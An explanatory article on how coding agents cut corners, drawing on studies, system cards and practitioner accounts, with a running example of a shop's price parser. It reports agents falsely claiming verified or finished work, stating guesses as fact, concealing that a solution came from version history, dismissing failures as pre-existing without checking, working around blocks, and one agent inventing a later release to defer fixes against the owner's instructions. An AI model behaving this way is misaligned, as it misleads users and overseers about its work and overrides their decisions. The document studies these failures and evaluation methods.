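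An agent's false claim to have read a file is easy to detect, because the agent has to call a tool to read a file and the session log shows which files it opened. A short script could have compared the log with the list of 80 file names before anyone read the report. This would not prove that the agent had examined any file carefully, but it would have identified the 69 files it never opened.

Large comparisons of pull requests seem more reassuring. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by humans. Agents scored 0.86 and humans 0.88 on how closely each pull request's description matched its commit messages. Agents scored slightly higher on the quality of the commit messages, with 0.72 against 0.68. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also finds agents' descriptions generally consistent with their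 edits.

These scores measure how closely texts resemble each other, so they can be high even when every text omits a failing test. If an agent writes "fix German prices" on the commit and "fixes German price parsing" on the pull request, the two match closely even if refunds are still wrong.

### Summaries of failed sessions

Anthropic tests for such omissions directly and describes its method in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of a model it announced in June 2026. The evaluators take coding sessions from earlier training runs that contain clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, missing features that the user requested, or design decisions that nobody approved. They place a session in the model's context as if the model had just done the work, then add a user message asking for a summary, either as a status report or as a pull request description.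 The wording can be neutral or flattering, as in "Looks like you did a great job!" The model fails if it does not tell the user about the failures.

Earlier Claude models failed on more than half of the sessions. Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog that reviewed the card, reports failure rates of 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but was much more forthcoming than all the other Claude models it tested.

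Anthropic deliberately chose sessions in which the original model had given a misleading summary. The sessions are therefore harder than average, and these percentages do not estimate how often the models mislead users in ordinary work. The choice may also exaggerate the improvement in newer models, because older models probably resemble the original ones and would tend to make the same false claims. A newer model that behaves differently does not have this disadvantage. A fair comparison would also need sessions in which newer models had given misleading summaries.

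The summary test uses shorter sessions than those in which Anthropic has seen similar failures in real use. In the same card, Anthropic (2026) calls this and its other diligence tests relatively simple "toy" evaluations, and says the model is most likely to fail in long sessions. It still expects the models' relative results on the summary test to predict their behaviour in practice. The drop from 65.2% to about 4% is large enough that some real improvement seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

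The test measures only whether the model's report is honest. A model that builds half of the requested features and lists the missing half passes, so a model can have a low failure rate and still leave much of the work unfinished.

### What 886 sessions contained

Anthropic also examined 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 inside the company. It had Claude search the transcripts for mistakes that were unambiguous and seemed fixable, or that a competent employee would not make. Grouping the results gave these counts for the problems it illustrates:

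| Problem | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it was not | 16 | 1.8% |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 | 0.5% |
| Invented details that it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In one example of falsely verified work, an employee had asked Claude to rebuild a revenue report. Claude checked the new workflow's types and structure and simulated its permissions, but never ran it. It then wrote that it had verified the change "end-to-end". When the employee ran the workflow, it immediately gave an error. Claude had done the checks it listed, but it misdescribed what they covered.

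Anthropic describes an unverified guess that had more serious consequences. Claude was monitoring a new release and reported no errors, but it had searched for one error name while about 77,000 errors accumulated under another. Even after the employee learned of the incident, Claude's count of the errors was too low by a factor of 20. In a case of invented detail, Claude warned that one customer's requests might run with another customer's credentials. It had opened a test session to investigate but did nothing in it.

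Smaller overstatements also turn up in sessions that went well. Anthropic picked several sessions of roughly median value to show typical use. In one that it rates as largely successful, Claude presented a pull request as "verified by tonight's run" even though the code had changed after the run. The employee had to push Claude to run the final version. A harness could catch this mistake by comparing the times of the last edit and the last successful check.

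At a rate of 1.8%, a team that ran 100 such sessions a day would receive about two false reports of finished or verified work daily. The true rate could be higher, because Claude was looking for clear cases and a reviewer who has only the transcript can recognise a false statement only if something else in the transcript contradicts it. In the revenue, monitoring and credentials cases, a later failure or a question from the employee revealed the mistake, but a reviewer might not notice a wrong guess that nobody challenged.

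Omissions are even harder to find. Anthropic describes a training session in which the project's version history contained the finished solution to the task. Nothing forbade the agent from consulting it, and the agent did. Its final message presented a clean result without mentioning where the solution came from. A reader would assume that the agent had worked it out itself, even if every sentence in the message was true.

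Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When instructed in a system prompt to assert something it knows is false, it complies more often if it judges the harm to be low. The system card for Mythos 5.1 has no section on the summary test, so it gives no figure to compare directly with the 4.6%.

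### Whether disclosure is enough

Suppose the agent patches only the shop's invoices and writes in its closing message, "German invoices are now correct. Refunds and reports still misread German prices." The message is accurate, but people disagree about whether the agent has still failed.

Arguably, the patch is still a shortcut even if the agent reports it honestly, because it meets all three conditions either way. The user asked for German prices to come out right, and repairing `parse_price` would have taken no more code than the patch. The owner also has to read the message, understand it and ask again. If the agent runs overnight, nobody may see the message until morning, and in a long report the owner may miss it altogether. A comment in the code is even less likely to reach an owner who never reads the code.

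The opposing view is that a disclosed shortcut should not be called a failure, because the owner knows what remains and can have it repaired before any customer receives a wrong refund. A partial fix with a note is sometimes the best available outcome, for example when the full repair needs information that only the owner has. Evaluators who penalise disclosed shortcuts as heavily as concealed ones would also give developers no reason to prefer models that disclose.

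In a test of data analysis, Anthropic gave models a small program with a flaw in it and asked for an analysis. In one case, 2 of 42 user records had no age, and the existing script counted both as 0. If the other 40 ages averaged 42, for example, the two zeros would lower the mean to 40. Opus 4.8 corrected the script first, acknowledged that this went beyond the literal request, and explained how to undo it. Mythos 5 kept the zeros, called them a convention, warned that they pulled the statistics down, and offered a one-line change.

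Both models disclosed the flaw. Anthropic considers Mythos 5's response weaker because the model was less explicit about the consequences and less likely to fix the problem. It also found that Mythos 5 tended to present such flaws as deliberate design decisions. This criticism is fair because a user who reads "convention" may think someone chose the zeros for a good reason. However, some users would object to Opus 4.8 changing a script they had only asked it to run.

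Evaluators can avoid much of the dispute by scoring the work and the report separately. The invoice patch fails on the work with either message, but its report passes if the message is accurate and fails if the message is "German prices are fixed". An owner who reads the accurate message can have the refunds repaired with one more request, while one who reads the false message may not learn of the problem until a customer complains.

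## Existing bugs that agents find and leave

The shop's tax test was failing before the agent edited anything, and the user's request did not mention it. The failure points to a pre-existing defect, a bug that was in the program before the agent's first edit. Suppose the configuration still contains the 16% tax rate that Germany used for half of 2020, although the rate is now 19%. On an order of 1,000 euros before tax, the test expects 190 euros of tax and the program calculates 160. An agent working on the price parser might do any of the following:

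- It runs only the order test, stops when that passes, and never notices the defect.
- It runs all the tests and sees the failure, but its closing message covers only the parser.
- It reports the failure and leaves the tax rate alone.
- In a version of the shop where the tax test used to pass, it breaks the tax calculation and then reports that the test was already failing.

The session log alone shows whether an agent never saw the failure or saw it and left it out of the message. It is harder to tell an honest report from a false one because the wording can be identical, as with "The tax test was already failing", which is true in one session and false in another.

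### Running the tests on the untouched version

To find out which it is, someone has to run the same test on the code as it stood before the agent's first edit. An agent that has already made changes can restore that version in a second folder with Git, the tool that most projects use to record their history:

```bash
# 4f2a91c is the last commit before the agent's first edit
git worktree add ../shop-before 4f2a91c
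cd ../shop-before
python -m pytest tests/test_tax.py
```

The agent's edits stay where they are, and the two results can be compared:

| Untouched version | After the agent's edits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails: 160 instead of 190 | Fails: 160 instead of 190 | The defect is pre-existing |
| Passes | Fails | The agent's edits broke the calculation |
| Fails: 160 instead of 190 | Fails: `config.TAX_RATE` does not exist | The agent has added a second fault |
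| Fails: 160 instead of 190 | Passes | The agent fixed the rate, or changed the test |

The third row is easy to miss. If the agent deletes the tax rate while tidying the configuration, the test fails both before and after, and an agent that compares only passes and failures will call the failure pre-existing. It also has to compare the error messages. Tests that depend on a network or the time of day may need several runs on each version. If the user had unsaved or uncommitted work when the session began, the last commit is not exactly the version the agent received.

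*ANTE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents to anticipate what will happen before they act, quotes a session in which an agent properly checked whether test failures predated its change. Near the end of its task, the agent ran the tests without the change and found 13 failures, all from network errors. It described them as pre-existing only after this check.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that most agents blame a failing test on something other than their latest changes without checking whether it failed before them. The study gave ten agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 tasks in which a feature grows over two to ten stages. Each agent kept building on its own code, and the researchers ran hidden tests after every stage without telling it the results. In 367 stages, the last test that the agent itself ran was failing. The agent said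 the failure was unrelated or pre-existing in 321 of those stages (87.5%), but it had first run the test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of the 321.

The remaining 298 dismissals were not checked, so nobody knows how many were false. Some were probably true. A failing test was only weak evidence that the agent had got the new feature wrong, since stages that ended with one passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour 45.2% of the time, compared with 52.7% for stages that ended with a passing test. But a failure that is older than the current request can still be the agent's fault, because the code at the start of a later stage includes the agent's own earlier work.

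Agents break working code often enough that a claim that a bug is "pre-existing" needs checking. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) followed agents through 280 chains of successive requests and examined the first failure in each chain that had one. In 38.5% of these failures, all the tests for the new request passed and only earlier behaviour broke. Every broken test had passed on the code that the agent received, so "pre-existing" would have been false for all of them, and running the tests once on that code would have shown it. Wang and colleagues found such damage in only 3.3% of the runs whose new feature worked. That figure is not directly comparable with the 38.5%, which is a share of first failures.

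Calling a failure pre-existing is a claim about its cause, and agents sometimes state causes they have not established. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 25 of these claims, the agent had presented a possible cause as established. For example, an assessment of a silent audio player had suggested that one component might not be receiving sound, but the final report stated as fact that the component carried none. The study has no separate category for failures that agents call pre-existing, so it gives no rate for them.

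### A stop hook that matches phrases

In spring 2026 the programmer Ben Vanik published a stop hook that blocks Claude Code from dismissing any failure. It came with *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), in which Claude analyzes Vanik's session logs and attributes a drop in quality to reduced reasoning.

The script searches the agent's last message for dozens of phrases, such as "not caused by my" and "existing bug". If it finds one, it sends the agent a correction and makes it continue. The correction for "pre-existing" begins "NOTHING IS PRE-EXISTING" and tells the agent that its own work caused the failure. Other phrases on the list have to do with stopping early or asking whether to continue. The published counts cover 8 to 25 March 2026:

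| Category | Firings | Example phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing responsibility | 73 | "not caused by my changes" |
| Asking permission | 40 | "should I continue?" |
| Stopping early | 18 | "good stopping point" |
| Labelling a known limitation | 14 | "future work" |
| Citing the length of the session | 4 | "continue in a new session" |
| Published total | 173 | |

The categories add up to 149, which leaves 24 firings unaccounted for, and the analysis's daily log adds up to 176. Dismissals of responsibility therefore made up between 42% and 49% of the firings. The script may inflate that share because it checks for dismissals first and stops at the first phrase it finds. A message that dismisses a failure and also asks permission to continue counts only as a dismissal.

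The analysis reports no firings before 8 March and treats the jump from zero as a sign that the model got worse. But Vanik added every phrase after a specific incident, so the list fits the wording of the period when those incidents happened. The analysis does not give the hook's installation date, so the zero may only mean that the hook did not exist yet. Vanik was also running many more agents by then, with 119,341 requests to the model in March compared with 1,498 in February. However, the hook recorded nothing on 7 March, the busiest day. If it was already running that day, the zero is stronger evidence that the model got worse.

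A match also does not show that the agent's claim was false. The hook would fire on "The tax test has a pre-existing failure, which I confirmed on the starting commit" and on "All pre-existing tests pass". But an agent that broke the tax calculation could write "that test was already red" and stop without triggering the hook. The 73 firings measure how often agents used certain wording. To count the false claims among them, someone would have to rerun the tests for each one.

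The hook's rule is based on the assumption that "all builds and tests are green upstream", meaning that everything passes in the shared version of the project from which the agent starts. Where a team enforces that, a new failure almost certainly comes from the agent's edits, and the rule prevents many arguments about the cause. The rule is wrong in the shop, where the hook would report that the agent's parser had broken the tax calculation. The agent might then waste time searching the parser for the cause or change the test to remove the failure. After one correction in a turn, the hook also lets the agent stop without checking whether it has fixed anything.

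A better version could use the same phrases to trigger a check. When the message contains "pre-existing", the script would run the failing tests on the starting commit and block the agent only if the tests passed there.

### Defects that the user never hears about

A hook that reads an agent's messages can't catch a defect the agent doesn't mention. Agents seem to stay silent most often because they never noticed the defect. Wang and colleagues found that in stages that followed a failed stage, agents didn't notice the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, which suggests that detection is a bigger problem than repair. These errors were in the agents' own earlier code, and may be harder or easier to spot than errors in someone else's. The researchers also kept their tests hidden, so the agents had no failing test to look at unless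 they wrote one.

Telling agents to look for bugs would not necessarily solve the problem. *PROBE* (2026) asks agents to search whole projects and compares what they find with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers later fixed. The agents tended to find different bugs from the ones the maintainers considered worth fixing.

Sometimes the agent sees a problem but the user never learns of it. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a session on Django, a Python framework for building websites. The agent worked out that, with certain custom user accounts, changing a password and then opening the site on another device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout. It did not tell the user this in its progress reports.

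To measure how much information gets lost this way, Xu and colleagues wrote 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 coding tasks. A model answered 92.7% correctly when it read the full record of a session and 52.0% when it read only the agent's reports. Many of the questions concern details that no supervisor would need, but the gap was still about 36 percentage points on questions that two other models both judged relevant to supervision.

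The agents still had the information. They answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when Xu and colleagues asked them directly. A user who asks "Did you see any other failures or risks?" before closing the session may therefore learn about defects that the report left out.

Human annotators found that the largest group of missing facts consisted of ones the reports mentioned, but in too little detail to answer the question. For example, a report might say "One unrelated test still fails", when the shop's owner needs to know which test it is, what it expected and whether it failed on the old version.

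As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to plant an unrelated bug in an ordinary coding task and measure whether the agent reports it. Two come close:

- Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted one to four defects in each of five sets of files. They recorded separately whether the faulty lines reached the model and whether its report identified the problem. Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that really had opened them all. But the request was to review the files, so the agents were supposed to be looking for problems.
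- *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) gives agents ordinary development tasks and uses tests from later real fixes to see whether they anticipated defects that the request did not mention. Here nobody tells the agent to look for bugs, but the defects are in the code that the agent is writing.

Combining the two designs would fill the gap. An evaluator could put the wrong tax rate in a file that the agent has to open to repair the parser, without mentioning the error. The evaluator could then check the log to see whether the agent read the line, and the closing message to see whether it reported the error. Testing agents on a second copy of the project with the correct rate would show how often they raise false alarms, which matters because users will soon skip an agent's bug reports if too many are false.

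### Known bugs put off to a later release

Disclosure does not always resolve the problem either. An account published in 2026 by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, gives an example. The author, who maintains an open-source bug-finding tool, was using Claude Cowork to plan the work and hand it to a separate Claude Code agent. There was no deadline, and the author had told the planning agent that every outstanding fix would go into the current release.

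The agent kept proposing to move fixes into a later release, which it called "carry-forward". When the author asked what the term meant, the agent admitted that it had invented the release. Within a day it had deferred 11 of 15 findings from a code review. The author told it to fix everything on the list. The next morning it proposed shipping with seven known bugs, documented for later, and cited the rule against deferral to justify this.

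All of these bugs were easy to see. The owner had already decided whether to release, and the agent reopened that decision each time. A list of seven known bugs would have been just what the owner needed if they had still been deciding.

Claude searched about six weeks of the author's chat history and found more than a dozen such incidents. In five of them, the rule against deferral was present in the same conversation. The separate Claude Code agent, which had its own memory, also offered deferral as an option, so a single confused conversation is unlikely to explain the pattern. But these incidents come from one person's experience on one project, and there is no count of the fixes that the agents made without suggesting deferral, so they don't show how often agents defer fixes. The agent's own explanations, such as "velocity pressure", are even weaker evidence because, as the author warns,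 a model asked why it did something will give a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

### What a leftover defect costs the next task

The harm from leaving a bug depends on what people later build on it. Two studies measure this by giving an agent the same task twice, once on code written by human developers and once on code written by an agent.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. After making the first change, an agent attempts the second twice, once starting from code with the developers' version of the first change and once from code with its own version. The third change is tested the same way. Both attempts use the same request, model and hidden tests, so on average any difference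 in the results comes from the starting code. Five coding systems with two models each produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

In 1,349 of the pairs (68%), the agent-built starting code already failed tests from earlier tasks. The results depend heavily on whether it did:

| Agent-built starting code | Pairs | Fully correct, from developers' code | Fully correct, from agent's code | Difference on the new request alone |
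|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |

"Fully correct" means that the new request works and all the earlier tests pass. Part of the drop from 23.7% to 1.9% is built into the measure, because an agent that starts with failing code has to repair it to count as fully correct. The last column is a fairer guide to the harm because it counts only the new request. By that measure, agents succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often on code that was already failing.

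Some of these failures are not bugs in the usual sense. In 28% of the failing starting points, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the code lacked something that a later task might need. When Pan and colleagues looked only at cases where the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, the loss on the new request was 4.4 points.

In one case, an agent had to add a function to unidiff, a Python library that reads records of changes to files, so that it could accept such a record as text. The agent split the text into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. Its next task was to make another part of the library accept text. The agent solved this when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it found and reused its earlier line-splitting code and failed for the same reason, leaving the bug in two places.

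When the agent-built code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.3 points better on it than on the developers' code. Without the tasks that earlier edits had already solved or that the researchers could not check, the difference was 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1. The result for the new request alone is less certain, because the interval includes a loss of almost 4 points.

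Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) partly disagree in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. Their framework, CodeThread, deletes the contents of some functions in a real project and has an agent rewrite them. If the agent's version passes all the existing tests, an agent then works on the same follow-up task from the rewritten code and, separately, from the human original. Since the starting code passes its tests in both cases, the SWE-Maintain result would predict little or no difference.

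Yet agents more often did worse on the agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for the model GLM 4.7 on one of the four benchmarks, while a few combinations of model and benchmark showed no loss or a gain. When agents succeeded from only one of the two starting points, it was the human code 64% of the time. Common measures of code complexity did not explain the difference. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code checks inputs or handles errors, for instance by supplying a default for a missing value where the original would have raised an error. The existing tests had not caught these changes, and the next round of edits left them unchanged in 86% of the 262 cases that Patel and colleagues examined. A judging model traced the failed test to the changed behaviour in only about a fifth of the cases, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

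The studies may disagree because they used different kinds of task or different models. CodeThread's models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are older. Both results also fit a simpler explanation, that hidden faults in the starting code cause the harm and tests catch some of them. If so, most of the harm disappears when the starting code passes the earlier tests, and how much remains depends on how thorough the tests are.

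Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect in tasks where each stage extends the same feature. Agents passed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and in 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Task difficulty explains little of this gap, because it was nearly as wide when the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same task. In SWE-Maintain, by contrast, more than a quarter of the later tasks do not depend on the earlier ones. A leftover defect seems to do the most harm when the next request depends on the code that contains it.

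Neither SWE-Maintain nor FeatureArc shows what happens after an agent knowingly leaves a bug, because the agents could not see the hidden tests. The damage to later work should be similar, though, since the next agent receives the same faulty code either way. In SWE-Maintain, the next agent also has no memory of the previous session. A warning in a closing message helps the next agent only if the user acts on it or records it where that agent will look, such as the project's list of open bugs.

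In the shop, the report about the tax test is therefore useful only for a short time. If the owner next asks to show tax on refunds, a new agent may copy the 16% rate from the invoices, just as the agent in the unidiff case copied its own line splitting. The owner would then have to correct two calculations and reissue a batch of wrong refunds. The first agent could have prevented this by changing one line when it saw the test fail.

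## Patching the symptom instead of the cause

Even when an agent works on the bug that the user reported, it may correct only the place where the bug shows. That is a symptom patch. A root-cause fix changes the code that produces the wrong result, so everything that uses this code becomes correct at once. In the shop, the wrong number comes from `parse_price` and shows up in three places:

| Reading of "1.299,00" | Original code | Inline check in the invoices | Repaired `parse_price` |
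|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 1.30 | 1,299.00 | 1,299.00 |
| Refunds | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1,299.00 |
| Reports | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1,299.00 |

The order test passes after either change. But the original code charged and refunded the same wrong amount, and with the inline check the two amounts no longer match.

Some symptom patches also go wrong when someone finally repairs the cause. Suppose the agent had noticed that the invoice was too low by a factor of 1,000 and written this:

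```python
# invoices.py
def item_price(item):
    return parse_price(item.price) * 1000
```

The order test passes. Once another developer repairs `parse_price`, the same line charges 1,299,000 euros.

*OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists two related faults separately. A wrong-layer fix changes the wrong component, and a partial fix repairs some affected paths but leaves others broken. The inline check has both faults, since it is in the wrong file and fixes the problem for only one of three callers.

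### When a symptom patch is the right choice

An owner who needs correct invoices tonight may choose to patch only the invoices. Besides being faster, this avoids changing a shared function, which would affect everything that calls it. If the reports also read prices from an American supplier, the repaired parser would turn "1,299.00" into about 1.30, an error that the original code doesn't make. An owner who can't check the reports until morning may reasonably leave the parser unchanged and stop refunds until someone has repaired it. The patch needs a note explaining what it works around and when to remove it.

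The case is harder when the agent may not change the faulty code. Suppose `parse_price` belongs to a package that another company maintains, and the instruction file forbids changes to it. The agent can still write a function in the shop's own code that reads German prices correctly, switch all three callers to it, and tell the owner to report the bug to the other company. This is not a shortcut, because the agent has done everything requested even though the cause remains. Working around the package only in the invoices would be a shortcut, because other callers would still misread German prices. In both cases, checking which callers are still wrong is more useful than checking whether the edit touched the faulty line.

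### Missing the cause, or finding it and patching anyway

A symptom patch can be a shortcut or an honest mistake, depending on whether the agent had found the cause. There is evidence of both.

The best evidence for misjudgement comes from *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), which analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks checked by human annotators. There were 55 tasks that no agent solved, and for 12 of them the developers' own fix changed at most ten lines in a single file. The researchers compared the best agent's patch for each of these 12 tasks with the developers' fix. The agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten, but it misjudged where or how widely to make the change in ten of the 12.

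One of these tasks concerns matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution setting and stores the original value separately. When a program saved a figure, it saved the doubled value, so each cycle of saving and loading doubled it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The developers fixed this with three lines that restore the original value before saving. The best agent understood the doubling but tried to prevent it at the point of display, which took edits to four files and so saved no work.

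Some of the ten cases are not symptom patches. According to the study's labels, one agent made a broader change than the developers did, and another followed the fix suggested in the bug report, whereas the developers redesigned the code. The 12 tasks show that strong agents can misjudge the cause of a simple bug, but not how often they do, because Mehtiyev and Assunção picked the tasks from those that every agent had failed.

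Among the 19 agents, those that made their first edit later tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68). This is relevant to complaints in 2026 that Claude Code was reading fewer files before editing. But the stronger models also tended to start editing later, so the delay itself may not be the reason they solved more tasks.

An agent that has misjudged the cause of a bug is unlikely to find out from its own tests. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a small open model write tests for a fixed collection of correct and incorrect repairs. Only 26.8% of the repairs that passed its tests were correct, and special training raised this to 41.7%. They point out that a test can be based on the same misunderstanding of the bug as the patch. In the shop, an agent that blames the invoice code will naturally write a test that checks an invoice, and the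 inline check will pass that test.

Most of the evidence of agents finding the cause of a bug but patching the symptom anyway comes from individual programmers. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a diary published at New York University in February 2026, describes work on a Python program that analyses code in a specialised language. The author mainly used Claude Opus 4.5, for at least 15 hours a day, and found that it often worked in "close the issue" mode, looking for the smallest patch that passed the current tests.

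For example, the program had to decide whether a word in the code was a variable, a theorem or a definition. The agent used text patterns, recognised that they weren't sufficient, and added more rules of thumb, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable. When the author told it to look for the root cause of a bug, it could sometimes name it, but then often wrote that a proper fix would be a lot of work and that it preferred the simplest fix further downstream.

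This comes close to the clearest kind of shortcut. The author also found that the agent could efficiently build a better design from a rough idea of it. That shows the agent could write the code, but not that it would have thought of the design without help. The stated reason, too much work, is weaker evidence, as is the "velocity pressure" another agent cited for deferring fixes.

*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) gives a smaller example from the software consultancy Thoughtworks. Doernenburg was adding support for the code-hosting service GitLab to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether software builds have succeeded. Only some requests to GitLab need an access token, but the agent had written functions that always required one, so the compiler rejected a call that might not have a token. Doernenburg pasted the error message into the coding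 tool, which changed the call to send an empty string whenever the token was missing.

The program compiled, but an empty string now meant "no token", and every other call to the function would have needed the same change. The proper fix was to add one question mark to the type in the function's declaration, which is how Swift marks a value as optional. The request pointed to the symptom because the user supplied only the compiler error, which is reported at the call. An agent that assumes the fault is where the error is reported will often make this mistake.

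Doernenburg calls the account an anecdote. The tool that produced the empty string ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the summer of 2025, and Doernenburg later got better code from Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, though still with duplicated logic and needless complexity. The diary also predates the current models. Such accounts show how a symptom patch comes about, including details that a benchmark would not record, such as an agent naming the cause and declining to fix it. They cannot show how often agents patch symptoms, because people write down the patches that annoyed them and neither author counted the bugs that the agent fixed properly.

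### Programs that grow by patches

One inline check does limited damage to a program's structure, but the damage is greater if an agent handles every new request by adding code at the nearest convenient place. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents' code changes over a series of requests. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight checkpoints, 196 in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation.

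The specifications describe only what the program must do when someone runs it. They don't prescribe functions or files, and the agent never sees the tests, so it has to choose the design itself and live with the result. In the `code_search` problem, for example, the agent builds a tool that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or text patterns.
2. Add JavaScript and C++.
3. Search by the structure of the code, for instance for any call to a certain function.
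4. Add more selective rules and automatic corrections.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

The researchers track two signs of declining quality. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. Their starting point is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is 1 for a function without decisions and rises by one with each `if` or loop. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

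```text
mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion   = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions
verbosity = duplicated or wasteful lines ÷ all lines
```

For example, a program might have one function of complexity 16 and 100 lines, with a mass of 160, and five functions of complexity 4 and 16 lines, with a mass of 16 each. Its erosion is 160 ÷ 240, or 0.67. If the agent handles the next request by adding ten branches and 44 lines to the large function, the function's mass rises to 312 and erosion rises to 0.80. If the agent instead puts the ten branches into two new functions of 25 lines each, erosion falls to 0.53.

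The researchers ran 15 models and applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each:

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Typical growth in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical growth in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
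| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Human code also tends to get more verbose over time, but by much less. The growth rates are only roughly comparable, because a step for the agents is a whole new specification, while a step for the repositories is the interval between two sampled commits. The agents also started from nothing and were instructed that they only had to satisfy the specification. Developers of an established project usually have reviewers who expect more.

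In an extreme example, the main function Opus 4.7 wrote for a problem called `forge` grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python module to read the user's options. The last version read seven options with hand-written code that repeated the same two branches for each one.

No agent completed any of the 36 problems. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test, including those carried over from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. Counting only the tests for the new specification, that figure was 28.1%. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, still listed no newer model in October 2026, so current agents may do better.

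Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the next checkpoint passed (−0.02), so the study does not support the conclusion that erosion caused the failures. Its correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was also weak (0.17), and the number of lines predicted cost much better (0.50). Inherited bugs do make later requests harder, as the SWE-Maintain results showed, but poor structure alone may mostly make code unpleasant to read and slower to change.

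### One function, three ways to extend it

Gabriel Orlanski looks more closely at the third checkpoint of `code_search` in *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a blog post based on an earlier version of the benchmark with 20 problems. By then, the program has a function that goes through the search rules and handles two kinds, exact text and text patterns. The agent has to add a third kind, which searches by structure. In outline, GPT-5.2-Codex produced this:

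```python
def find_matches(text, rules):
    matches = []
    for rule in rules:
        if rule["kind"] == "exact":
            ...    # search, then build a result
        elif rule["kind"] == "regex":
            ...    # search, then build a result
    for rule in rules:
        if rule["kind"] == "pattern":
            ...    # search, then build a result in two more places
    return matches
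```

The real function has more than 140 lines. It goes through the rules twice and contains four copies of the code that builds a result. If a later specification adds a field to every result, the agent has to change all four, and a missed copy would give incomplete results for only some searches. Orlanski would have restructured the function so that each kind of rule contains its own search:

```python
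def find_matches(text, rules, language):
    for rule in rules:
        if language in rule.languages:
            yield from rule.search(text)
```

A fourth kind of rule would then need no change to this function at all.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max kept the old function for the two old kinds of rule, made it skip the new kind, and handled that kind in a separate loop elsewhere. That also left several places to update. Opus 4.5 came closest to what Orlanski wanted. It added one branch to the existing function and put the new search in its own class, although the function then copied each result field by field to add a single value. Orlanski accepts a chain of `if` statements for so few kinds of rule, provided each search is kept separate, so the objection is to the repeated code and the second loop.

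In another of Orlanski's examples, a problem about simulating electronic circuits, Opus 4.5 had written a 65-line function that reads numbers. The next checkpoint required reading numbers with unknown digits as well. Instead of adding an option to the function, the agent wrote a 75-line near-copy, and both versions stayed unchanged through the remaining checkpoints. A bug in the duplicated code would have to be fixed in both functions, just as the inline check leaves the shop with two ways to read a price.

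In these functions, as in a symptom patch, the agent added code where the new requirement first affected the program and did not reconsider the code around it. Poor structure alone does not make the functions shortcuts if the request was only about results.

### What better prompts changed

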